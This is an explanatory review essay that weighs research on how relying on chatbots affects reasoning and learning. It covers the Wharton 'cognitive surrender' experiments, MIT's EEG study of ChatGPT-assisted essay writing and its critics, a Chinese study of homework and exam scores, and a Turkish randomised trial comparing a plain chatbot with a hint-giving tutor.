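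People could have done much better by checking. Suppose someone always keeps the chatbot's right answers and corrects its wrong ones as often as she would have solved the puzzle alone. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.46, she would be right 73% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46), 23 points better than copying. If *q* were 0.95, checking would raise her accuracy only from 95% to about 97%. Checking helps less as the AI becomes more reliable, and at some point it is no longer worth the time.

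The participants could not have known that *q* was 0.5. ChatGPT is usually right about simple arithmetic, and in the first two experiments nobody told them when it had been wrong. Trusting it may have been a reasonable guess, even though the researchers had set up the experiments to make that guess wrong.

### The authors' reply and two later tests

Shaw and Nave concede much of this. In their paper, they write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice when the AI is better than the person. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave said that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". The term describes how someone reached an answer, so a person can surrender and still have an answer that is probably right.

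The researchers worry about people who don't know when to stop relying on AI. Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost that the main issue was "calibration", or knowing when AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). On the call, he said the problem might develop when someone finds that AI is good at structured tasks such as coding, comes to trust it, and then relies on it for questions on which it is much less accurate. In terms of the rule above, this person applies a high estimate of *q* to a subject where *q* is low. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because all the questions were of one type.

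Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible reliance by using an AI that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make up an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

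In the first of these experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the conditions without payment, those with AI gave the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it in the experiment that measured confidence. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, people asked the AI less often and gave more right answers, but still fewer than people without AI.

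Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but this doesn't quite follow. Participants did not know the tool was unreliable, and the researchers found that leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the colour of a football shirt. The results do show how readily people accept a fluent answer instead of admitting that they don't know. They are related evidence on Shaw and Nave's findings rather than a replication, because the questions and the main outcome were different.

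Researchers can also separate surrender from sensible reliance by letting people find out how good the adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that argued for one of two possible answers. The AI was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that people could not tell the two apart.

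People do respond to evidence about an AI's accuracy, then, which counts against the idea that they stop thinking once a chatbot is available. But they don't respond as fully as they should. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw the AI get four questions in a row wrong. It then disagreed with them on a fifth, chosen because they were unsure of it. There were only two possible answers, so the AI's record was a good reason to reject the one it gave, but 61% of these participants switched to it.

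Sensible reliance probably explains much of what Shaw and Nave observed, especially in the experiments without feedback. But it can't easily explain why people still accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had money at stake and kept finding out that they had been wrong.

### Is it specific to AI?

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, call the experimental findings important but doubt that they amount to a new phenomenon. Philosophers have long studied epistemic deference, which means accepting a judgement because of who gives it. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without understanding the doctor's reasoning is surrendering in Shaw and Nave's sense. The critics expect a confident human adviser giving the same answers to produce the same results, including the link with trust.

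The Capitol Forum's host had asked the Wharton researchers a similar question two months earlier. Nave replied that AI is easy to use, always available and never tired, and that he would happily go to a human with those qualities. Shaw added that a doctor or a lawyer is an expert in one field, while a chatbot will answer questions about anything. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think such differences are a matter of degree and don't justify adding a new system to the account of the mind.

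In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants took an AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not doctors or experienced colleagues, so the gap may show only that the AI argued better than an ordinary person.

The critics also think "System 3" is a misnomer. They argue that a person can surrender only to something outside herself, so AI can't be both what she surrenders to and one of the systems of her own mind. Shaw and Nave do place System 3 outside the brain, but they also present it as part of how people now think, and it is hard to see how it can be both. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues have a rival theory to defend, in which AI acts as a "System 0" that filters information before a person starts thinking, as AI summaries in search results do. The dispute is about what to call the behaviour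 and where to place it in a theory, so it doesn't affect the accuracy scores.

### From puzzles to coursework

The MIT committee cited this paper in a passage about students, but Shaw and Nave did not study learning. They recruited participants through a university laboratory or online and had them answer seven puzzles in one sitting. The participants had no course to pass and no reason to remember anything afterwards. In the second and third experiments, Shaw and Nave used the unaided puzzle as a baseline, not to test whether earlier help from the chatbot had changed how well people reasoned alone. Liu and colleagues did test this, by taking AI away from people who had been using it.

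The experiments also didn't measure surrender in the committee's sense of turning to AI too soon. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people opened the chat and what they did with the answer, but their main results don't include how long people had tried before opening it. People didn't open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles.

The more important difference is that the committee was worried about students who get a right answer from a chatbot and learn nothing from it. In the Wharton experiments, accepting the chatbot's answer did harm only when the answer was wrong. When it was right, people's scores went up, which Shaw and Nave counted as a benefit. The rule about *p* and *q* doesn't help with the committee's concern, because an instructor who sets a problem already has the answer and wants the student to practise finding it. If the AI were always right, a student who copied every solution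 would get full marks on the homework but no practice. Sensible reliance is therefore a much weaker defence in a course than in an office, but the experiments can't show how much a student would lose.

Other researchers have since extended the term to learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, attributes a decline in what students retained to large-scale cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave's experiments don't establish this interpretation, and the decline could have other explanations.

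Shaw and Nave have themselves linked their work to education, but as a concern, not a finding. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said people should not be surrendering to AI in areas such as education and health care. He told The Capitol Forum that workers who rely on AI may lose skills they already have, whereas students "may never develop those skills in the first place". In April, he told PsyPost that his planned next steps included field studies in education.

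## The 2025 MIT study of brain activity during essay writing

Journalists repeatedly mentioned the committee's report alongside an MIT Media Lab study from fourteen months earlier. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. Some articles about the report quoted Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the study. In the Chinese article on ifeng, 科技小蘑菇 cited her as saying that ChatGPT users had barely engaged the brain networks that help people remember. The Korean summary by 정승필 cited the study, without naming her, as evidence that people who write with a chatbot struggle to recall their own text.

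Unlike the committee, the Media Lab researchers ran an experiment. It was small, and its best-known conclusion, that the effects of using ChatGPT last after people stop using it, is based on 18 participants.

### Three groups and a swap

The researchers recruited 60 students, aged 18 to 39, from five universities around Boston, and analysed data from 54. They randomly assigned 18 to each of three groups. The first group could use only ChatGPT. The second could search with Google, without its AI-written answers. The third, which the researchers called "brain-only", had no tools.

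Each student attended three sessions in the same group. At each session, they had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from the SAT, an American college admissions test. One question was whether people should always think before they speak. The researchers interviewed the students after every session. Human teachers and a specially built AI system marked the essays.

Only 18 people completed the fourth session. Nine who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had been writing unaided used it. All of them wrote on a topic they had already written about in an earlier session. The four sessions were spread over about four months, and a participant who attended all of them wrote for less than an hour and a half in total.

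### What the electrodes record

The students wore caps fitted with electrodes that recorded their brain activity while they wrote, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). When large numbers of brain cells are active in sync, they produce tiny voltage changes that electrodes can detect through the skull. EEG tracks the timing of these changes very well but is poor at locating their source, especially deep in the brain.

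The voltage rises and falls in rhythms of different speeds, which researchers sort into bands. Theta waves repeat roughly four to eight times a second, alpha waves about eight to twelve times, and beta waves faster than that. The bands tend to change with what a person is doing, and alpha, for example, often changes when someone turns their attention inwards. But no band corresponds to a single mental activity such as "thinking" or "learning".

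"Connectivity" is a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes. Kosmyna and colleagues used a directed measure, which estimates how much the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another a moment later, after accounting for the other electrodes. A strong connection suggests that two regions are working together. It isn't a physical link, and a weak connection doesn't mean that anything in the brain has been lost.

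### What they found

After the first session, the researchers asked each student to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. They also asked whether the students felt that the essay was their own.

| Group (18 students each) | Could not quote correctly, first session | Claimed full ownership, first session |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 | 9 |
| Search engine | 2 | 6 |
| No tool | 2 | 16 |

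The difference in quoting, 15 failures against 2, is unlikely to be a fluke even in groups this small. It had shrunk by the third session, when the students knew the question was coming, though 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users still failed. Much of the first result may therefore reflect how closely people read a text when they don't expect questions about it.

The findings on ownership are more mixed than the usual summary suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues report that ownership was lowest in the ChatGPT group. Three people in that group, and nobody in the others, said the essay wasn't theirs at all. Yet more ChatGPT users than Google users claimed full ownership. Of the 18 ChatGPT users, 15 couldn't quote their essay and 9 claimed full ownership, so at least 6 did both. That is a little like an illusion of learning, but feeling that one wrote an essay is different from believing that one learned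 from it.

In the EEG recordings, students who wrote without tools had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, those who used Google were in the middle, and those who used ChatGPT had the weakest. In the alpha band, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the no-tool group than in the ChatGPT group, and 42 were significantly stronger in the ChatGPT group. These numbers count the pairs of electrodes with a stronger connection in each group. They don't measure overall connectivity, so they don't show that it fell by almost half.

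In the swap, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose when they wrote without the chatbot, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, but their alpha and beta connectivity remained weaker than that of people who had worked without tools from the start. The students who moved from no tools to ChatGPT remembered more of their essays, and their connectivity increased. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University who studies creativity, pointed out that this is the opposite of what one would expect if using a chatbot simply lowers brain activity. Kosmyna suggested that the timing might matter, and that students may get more from AI if they have worked on the subject themselves first.

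### From the data to a "debt"

The researchers called the pattern "cognitive debt", meaning that people who repeatedly rely on AI avoid mental effort now but suffer for it later, for instance through weaker critical thinking or less creativity. The comparison comes from software, where in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham described hurriedly written code as a debt because it saves time at first but takes more time later.

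"Your Brain on ChatGPT" argues that using ChatGPT to write essays creates a "cognitive debt" that would grow over many essays. It interprets weaker brain connectivity during writing as a sign that ChatGPT users put in less mental effort, and so stored less of the essay in memory and felt less attached to it. When ChatGPT was taken away, their connectivity stayed below that of the practised unaided writers, which the paper treats as evidence that the effect lasted after they stopped using it.

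The first two steps are reasonable if the claim is only about what happened during the sessions. People who get a machine to write for them probably do work less hard. The third step depends on the swap, when the nine former ChatGPT users wrote one of these essays without help for the first time, while the unaided writers had already done so three times. The former ChatGPT users' weaker connectivity may reflect this lack of practice rather than an effect of ChatGPT. A fourth group that skipped the first three sessions and then wrote one essay without tools would have helped to separate the two explanations.

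The word "accumulation" in the paper's subtitle has even less support. To show that a debt builds up, researchers would need to compare people who had used AI for different lengths of time before stopping. Everyone who gave up ChatGPT in the fourth session had used it for three essays.

### The statistical objections

The most detailed critique is by four psychologists and epidemiologists in Vienna and Dresden. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulated the MIT team on important research and a valuable dataset, then listed problems they thought needed fixing before a journal published the study.

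They first calculated that the MIT researchers would have needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between three groups. That is a strict standard. The more common target is 80%, which requires about 100 participants by the same formula. With the study's 54 participants, the chance was roughly even. A study this small can easily miss real effects and tends to overestimate the ones it finds. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group.

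The study also made many comparisons, since 32 electrodes give 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs in each band. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of those pairs would be expected to look significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. The 121 alpha-band differences between the ChatGPT and no-tool groups are well above 50, but nearby electrodes pick up overlapping signals, so false results tend to cluster and the comparison with 50 is only a rough guide.

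Statisticians have standard corrections for running many tests, and Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that they applied one "when multiple comparisons were involved". Stanković and colleagues object that the paper doesn't give the level of correction, compares its p-values only with the ordinary 5% threshold, and mentions a limit of 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how the researchers chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the results would remain significant after a proper correction, though this doesn't show that the results are wrong.

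The critics also found that the results were less consistent than the abstract suggests. When counted in the same way as the other bands, beta connections favoured the ChatGPT group over the no-tool group. ChatGPT users also had stronger connectivity than Google users in some bands. On quoting, students who used Google did exactly as well as those who used no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people build up a debt in proportion to the help they get. Perhaps the harm comes only from handing over the writing itself, not from looking things up.

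One inconsistency affects the swap directly. In the results section, according to the critics, the former ChatGPT users were better at quoting their final essays than the people who had just started using ChatGPT. The discussion and abstract give the opposite result. Until the authors correct this, the recall result from the fourth session is weak evidence.

### Less connectivity, or a different task?

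Even if every EEG result held up in a larger sample, it would be hard to say what the results mean for learning. In the *Scientific American* article, reprinted from *Nature*, Kosmyna herself says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can be a sign of deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or being overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity might come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or less motivation.

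The groups were also doing different things. Students without tools spent the 20 minutes coming up with arguments and putting them into sentences, while students with ChatGPT spent at least part of the time writing prompts, reading and copying. These activities should produce different EEG recordings. Kosmyna and colleagues did not divide the task into stages such as finding ideas and drafting, which they list as a limitation, so they can't say whether ChatGPT users thought less about the essay throughout or just skipped the drafting. It would also help to record students who get a friend to write the essay. If their recordings looked the same as the ChatGPT users', the effect would come from handing over the work and have little to do with AI.

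The EEG recordings can't fully support the remark about memory networks. The hippocampus, which is central to forming new memories, lies deep in the brain, and the authors list it among the areas whose activity EEG can't locate precisely. They propose using functional magnetic resonance imaging, a type of brain scan, next. The quoting test is the study's better evidence about memory, but Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning, because a student can understand an argument and forget the wording. The MIT researchers also asked participants about their arguments but reported no results from that question.

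Forgetting text that one can look up also predates ChatGPT. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* cites the "Google effect", which psychologists described in 2011. People who expect to have internet access tend to remember how to find information but are less likely to remember the information itself.

How the students used ChatGPT may also have affected the results. Some told the researchers they were short of time, which could have led them to copy more than they would at home. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, called the paper interesting but said that students "would and should" interact with AI differently in the real world. He prefers chatbots that lead students to reflect instead of giving them answers, a kind the experiment didn't include.

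*Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* ("Cognitive debt or methodological deficit?"; Evangelista, 2026), published in a Brazilian journal, goes further than the Vienna and Dresden group. It criticizes the study's basic approach to knowledge as well as its technical flaws. One can conclude without accepting that broader criticism that the study measured effort and recall during one kind of essay writing, but never tested whether anyone had learned anything.

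### The authors' warnings

The researchers conceded much of this at the start. On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the findings preliminary and list seven limitations, including the small number of participants, all from neighbouring universities, and the use of one chatbot for one kind of task. They also say that future studies should follow memory, creativity and writing over a longer period. Scientific American reports that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long run, or how the brain responds in other tasks done with AI. "We don't have any of these answers in this paper," Kosmyna said. The listed limitations don't cover the correction for multiple comparisons or the contradictory quoting results, the objections a revised paper would most need to answer.

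Within two weeks of posting the paper, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) published *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, in which they answered "No!" to the question of whether AI is making people "dumber". They asked journalists not to use the words "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", and later added "brain scans" and "terrifying findings" to the list. They also complained that many people had used AI to summarise the paper. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted the request to journalists on June 21 and remarked that the paper had attracted a lot of poor coverage.

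The request didn't work very well. Nguyen wrote in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*, an essay for the philosophy site IAI, that an MIT study had found that AI "is rotting our brains".

The researchers share the blame for this with journalists. They ask people not to write that AI has a negative impact, but their abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. "Underperformed" is a strange word for an EEG reading if more connectivity isn't necessarily better. The title also made misreading easier, because a reader who sees "accumulation of cognitive debt" could understandably think that the researchers had observed a debt growing over time. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, an early critical reading, praised the work's creativity. Its main concern, a fair one,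 was how the media would interpret the work.

### Since 2025

The paper is still a preprint. The authors had submitted it to a journal by June 2025, when TIME (2025) covered it. They said they released it early to get quick feedback on a pressing topic, and they expected peer review to take four months to two years. WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, reported in September that reviewers had not finished. The Media Lab's page still cited the preprint in August 2026, and *PAUSE* (2026), a paper from that September about a tool that helps people notice when they are offloading too much to AI, also cites it as a preprint. China's national preprint platform dates the paper December 31, 2025, which may mean that the authors posted a revised version then. The abstract is unchanged, including the sentence about underperforming.

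Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more people. Other groups have recorded brain activity during ChatGPT use, and The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), a newsletter, includes some of their work in a survey of more than 30 studies on AI and the mind. Their recordings can show whether EEG differences appear elsewhere, but only repeating the swap with proper comparison groups would test the claim about lasting effects. Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in their FAQ that they had collected data for a second study, on "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from plain-language instructions. In August 2026 the FAQ still listed that study as in analysis. A 2026 MIT experiment on detecting fake news, discussed below, comes closer to testing what people can do without AI after using it.

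The term "cognitive debt" has spread faster than the evidence for it, especially in research on programming. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a November paper on AI-assisted software development, describes cognitive debt as an erosion of recall, comprehension and ownership, and treats it as "demonstrated experimentally" in writing tasks. The Media Lab study found lower recall and, on the whole, a weaker sense of ownership among ChatGPT users, but it has no results on comprehension and didn't show that any of the three declined over time.

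Others have given "cognitive debt" different meanings. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term for a decline in one person's engagement and skills, while the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses it for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own code. A theoretical paper, *Cognitive Debt* (2026), defines it as the accumulated work that a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. By that definition, people can clear the debt by working through the material by hand or testing themselves without help, and someone who uses AI only as a tutor doesn't accumulate any.

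That last definition is probably the most useful for education, because a teacher could measure it by taking away the chatbot and asking the student to redo the work or explain it. Kosmyna and colleagues came closest to this by requesting a quotation, which is much easier to ask for than an exam.

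## Better homework, worse exams, and the illusion of learning

The Chinese figures that 정승필 cited alongside the MIT report, an 18% rise in homework scores and a 20% fall in exam scores, come from real exams. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one county in central China, the oldest of them for 30 months. The researchers, who work at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong, also issued the paper through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists.

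The study attracted attention because of its size and length. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the evidence on AI and learning and found few large studies, few on schools and no long-term data. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* treats the Chinese results as a sign that the harm from pupils' unsupervised use of AI could outweigh the gains from the Bank's own controlled projects.

### Users and non-users

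In June 2025 the county's education bureau asked pupils when they had first used AI and how many hours a week they used it. About 80% had used it by then, most often the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau gave the researchers every pupil's marks in monthly closed-book exams, which cover seven or nine subjects. For 18,345 of the pupils, it also provided homework marks and the time between opening an assignment and handing it in.

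Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI or to avoid it. Strömberg and colleagues relied on the fact that pupils started at different times, and used a method called difference-in-differences. For pupils who started in a given month, they calculated

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

where *A*₀ is the AI users' average score in the month before they started and *A*₁ is their average some months later. *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the averages in the same two months for pupils who never took up AI. If the users go from 100 to 80 while the others stay at 100, the effect is −20. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affects both groups, such as an unusually hard exam. The researchers then averaged the results over all the starting months.

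The percentages are shares of the average score among pupils not using AI. If that average were 70 marks out of 100, a 20% fall would be 14 marks. This does not mean that a fifth more pupils failed, or that every pupil lost the same amount. The 18% and 20% figures describe the full effect, six to ten months after a pupil started using AI. Over all the months since pupils started, homework scores rose by 11% and exam scores fell by 13%. Homework time fell from 64 minutes per assignment to about 45.

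These effects are very large. In mathematics, the exam loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. If marks follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to around the bottom fifth. The paper gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations for the average over all subjects, but that figure looks larger partly because a pupil's good and bad subjects cancel out, so averages vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject.

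### Did AI cause the fall?

The method works only if the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel if nobody had used AI. Strömberg and colleagues can't observe that, but before the AI users started, their exam scores were within about 0.2% of the other pupils' and followed the same trend. The groups were also similar in sex, family income and parents' occupations. So weaker pupils choosing AI can't explain the result.

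Something else might have lowered pupils' marks at the moment they started using AI. A boy who loses interest in school, for example, may stop studying and begin copying from a chatbot in the same month, and his marks would have fallen anyway. The researchers have a good reply. Such collapses should then also appear among pupils who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone was, but they found only five non-users whose average fell by more than 20% over six months. To check whether teachers had changed their exams, the researchers also looked at exams that the whole county sat, and found a loss of about 23%.

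Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. This is what one would expect if AI caused the losses, but pupils chose their own hours, and those who cared least about learning may have used AI the most.

The weakest part of the data is the starting date, which pupils had to recall. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with an AI tool, but the researchers don't know whether they checked. One group of early users reported starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Doubao existed. By early 2023 their estimated loss was already around 25%. It is hard to see which tool Chinese teenagers could have used for so much of their homework by then, since even ChatGPT was accessible only by bypassing the national firewall.

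Most pupils started later, so errors among the few who started first would not overturn the monthly exam results. Such errors matter more for the entrance exams, the *Zhongkao* for senior high school and the *Gaokao* for university. Strömberg and colleagues report losses of 24% and 18% on these exams, but only for pupils who had used AI for at least two years by June 2025. Those pupils must have started by June 2023, when use was rare and Doubao had not yet appeared. Averaged over all users, the loss on either exam was about 5 to 7%. The researchers say their method is less secure here because they saw each entrance exam only once or twice.

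Even without random assignment, the study is good evidence that AI lowered many of these pupils' exam marks. I put much less weight on the exact size of the loss, and less still on the two-year figures for the entrance exams.

American data suggest a similar pattern. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes an analysis of millions of student interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. Many of these students now seem to finish assignments faster but learn less from them.

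### The pupils who kept their marks

Before AI, pupils in the Chinese county generally needed at least 50 minutes for a homework assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users. These fast finishers got about the same homework marks as a chatbot would have, and their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues call this "homework outsourcing".

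The other users spent 50 to 65 minutes. They got better homework marks than non-users who took equally long, and about the same exam marks. Their scores before AI had been average, so they do not seem to have been stronger pupils. The comparison suggests that AI does little harm to pupils who still put in the time, though the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect. These pupils may have had stricter parents or been better at studying with a chatbot.

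Lost homework time can't account for the whole fall in exam marks. The researchers estimate that pupils saved two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their learning time, while their marks dropped by 20%. Pupils may learn more per hour from practice than from sitting in class, and those who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks as well.

The losses varied between subjects and pupils. Marks in politics, geography and other social sciences fell by 27% on average, and marks in Chinese by only 9%. The top third of pupils lost 24% and the bottom third 16%, so AI narrowed the gap between them. For pupils five months into using AI, the estimated loss shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting.

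Most of these pupils didn't use a chatbot that tutors instead of answering, although such chatbots were already available to them at little or no cost. In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley (2026) contrasts AI with earlier educational software, citing an essay which argued that such programs often benefit only the 5% of students who use them as intended. The difficulty used to be getting students to use the software, but they have taken up AI on their own.

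### A randomised experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on the same question. The experiment took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty mathematics classes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

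The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. The control group practised with notes and a textbook. A second group had laptops with "GPT Base", a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints, never the full solution. Teachers had given it the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

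One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. GPT Base usually just gave the equation. GPT Tutor had instructions to first ask what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn anyone who took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, and graders from outside the school marked the papers.

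| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores practically unchanged, so its users avoided the drop seen with GPT Base but learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

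The loss in Turkey was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, against 0.84 for mathematics in China. Strömberg and colleagues say that the two results are similar in size, and the percentages are close, at 17% in Turkey and 20% in China. But the Turkish exams were hard, with an average of 32 out of 100, so 17% was only about five marks. One would expect a smaller effect in Turkey, where pupils had used the chatbot for one part of a single lesson before each exam.

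The estimate also depends somewhat on the analysis. The 17% comes from adjusting for pupils' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders. The simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had registered in advance gave a gap of 3.5 marks, or about 11%, which was in the same direction and statistically significant.

GPT Tutor's users did better in the exam than GPT Base's, and laptops don't explain that difference because both groups had them. The control pupils had none, which might weaken comparisons with them, since a laptop can itself be a distraction.

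### An old model that was often wrong

Both chatbots used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Today's leading models are far better at mathematics. The researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of cases, and in 8% it made only a calculation error.

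Bastani and colleagues found no clear evidence that pupils did badly on the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods. They matched each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled, then checked whether pupils lost most on exam problems whose counterparts GPT Base tended to get wrong, as they should have if bad reasoning had misled them. GPT Base's errors did lower practice scores, and arithmetic errors lowered them as much as faulty reasoning did, though a high-school pupil should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. The researchers concluded that pupils were copying without reading closely. The chat logs fit this, since GPT Base's users mostly asked for answers.

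So a more accurate model would probably not have improved the exam results. Pupils could have copied their way to better practice scores, and they would have seen fewer wrong answers that might make them suspicious. This is an inference, because nobody has rerun the experiment with a current model. GPT Tutor's results depend less on the model's age, since it already had the right answers, but a newer model might give better hints. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Alp Sungu, as saying they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". Sungu also said he hadn't expected AI to harm learning.

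### What counts as an illusion of learning

Worse exam marks show that pupils learned less, but not that they had an illusion of learning, because a pupil who copies her homework may know that she has learned nothing. To measure an illusion, researchers need to ask students how well they think they can do without AI, test the same students without it, and calculate how far the estimates exceed the results.

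Suppose two groups study the same material, one with AI and one without, and both predict an average of 80 on an exam taken without AI. The group that studied without AI averages 78, overestimating itself by 2 marks, while the AI group averages 62, overestimating itself by 18. Most people misjudge themselves a little, so the fair measure of AI's effect on overconfidence is the 16-mark difference, provided students were assigned to the groups at random.

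Suppose the AI group had predicted a score of 62. Its exam result would be just as bad, but the students would be under no illusion about how much they had learned and could decide to review the material. If the group had instead predicted 90 and scored 78, it would have learned as much as the other group but still have been under an illusion.

To detect an illusion of learning, researchers also have to ask students what they can do on their own, and ask before the students see their marks. A student who says that AI "helps" her may be thinking of her homework, and she may be right about that.

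By this definition, the Chinese study cannot show whether pupils had an illusion of learning, because Strömberg and colleagues never asked them how much they thought they had learned. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, a *South China Morning Post* article (Zhang, 2026), says beneath its headline that students may experience "a deceptive sense of fluency", which is a possible but untested explanation for the results. Strömberg and colleagues cite other people's work, including the Turkish experiment, as evidence that students misjudge how much they have learned.

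### What students believed

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked pupils to rate how much they had learned in the session, from "nothing at all" to "a great deal", and how well they had done in the exam, from "very poorly" to "excellent".

Pupils who used GPT Base scored lower than the control group but gave about the same ratings on both questions. Those who used GPT Tutor did no better than the control group, yet they rated their exam performance slightly higher and found the practice session more useful. Pupils in both chatbot groups also said they would give up more exam time for AI help than control pupils would. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, wrote that ChatGPT "seems to produce overconfidence".

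That is a fair reading, but the measurements are crude. Pupils didn't predict their marks, so the size of their error is unknown. GPT Base's users rated their learning slightly lower than the control group did. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't show that they felt no difference. The question about performance asked pupils to choose from options that included "below average", "average" and "above average". Everyone in a class had the same chatbot, so a pupil who compared herself with her classmates might have been right to call herself average. The question about how much pupils had learned doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of an illusion.

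The results of a newer experiment, which collected numerical estimates from students, look quite different. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students spent 35 minutes learning about a topic and writing an analytical essay on it, and were randomly assigned to do this with or without access to AI. All of them took knowledge tests without AI, and the researchers asked them to predict their scores and estimate how much AI would raise those scores.

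Students who had been allowed AI predicted that they would get 37.2% of the answers right, and those who hadn't predicted 37.8%. The actual average was 51.2%, so both groups underestimated how much they knew. AI raised scores by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, but the AI group's predictions were 0.6 points lower than the other group's. By the measure above, the AI group's illusion was slightly negative, because it underestimated its score by about 4.5 points more than the group without AI did.

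Students who had just worked without AI badly overestimated its benefit. They thought it would have raised their own scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect. Students who had used AI estimated their gain at 3.0 points, which was close to the truth. Both groups overestimated how much AI would help other people. Those without AI estimated a gain of 14.2 points, and those with it estimated 11.2.

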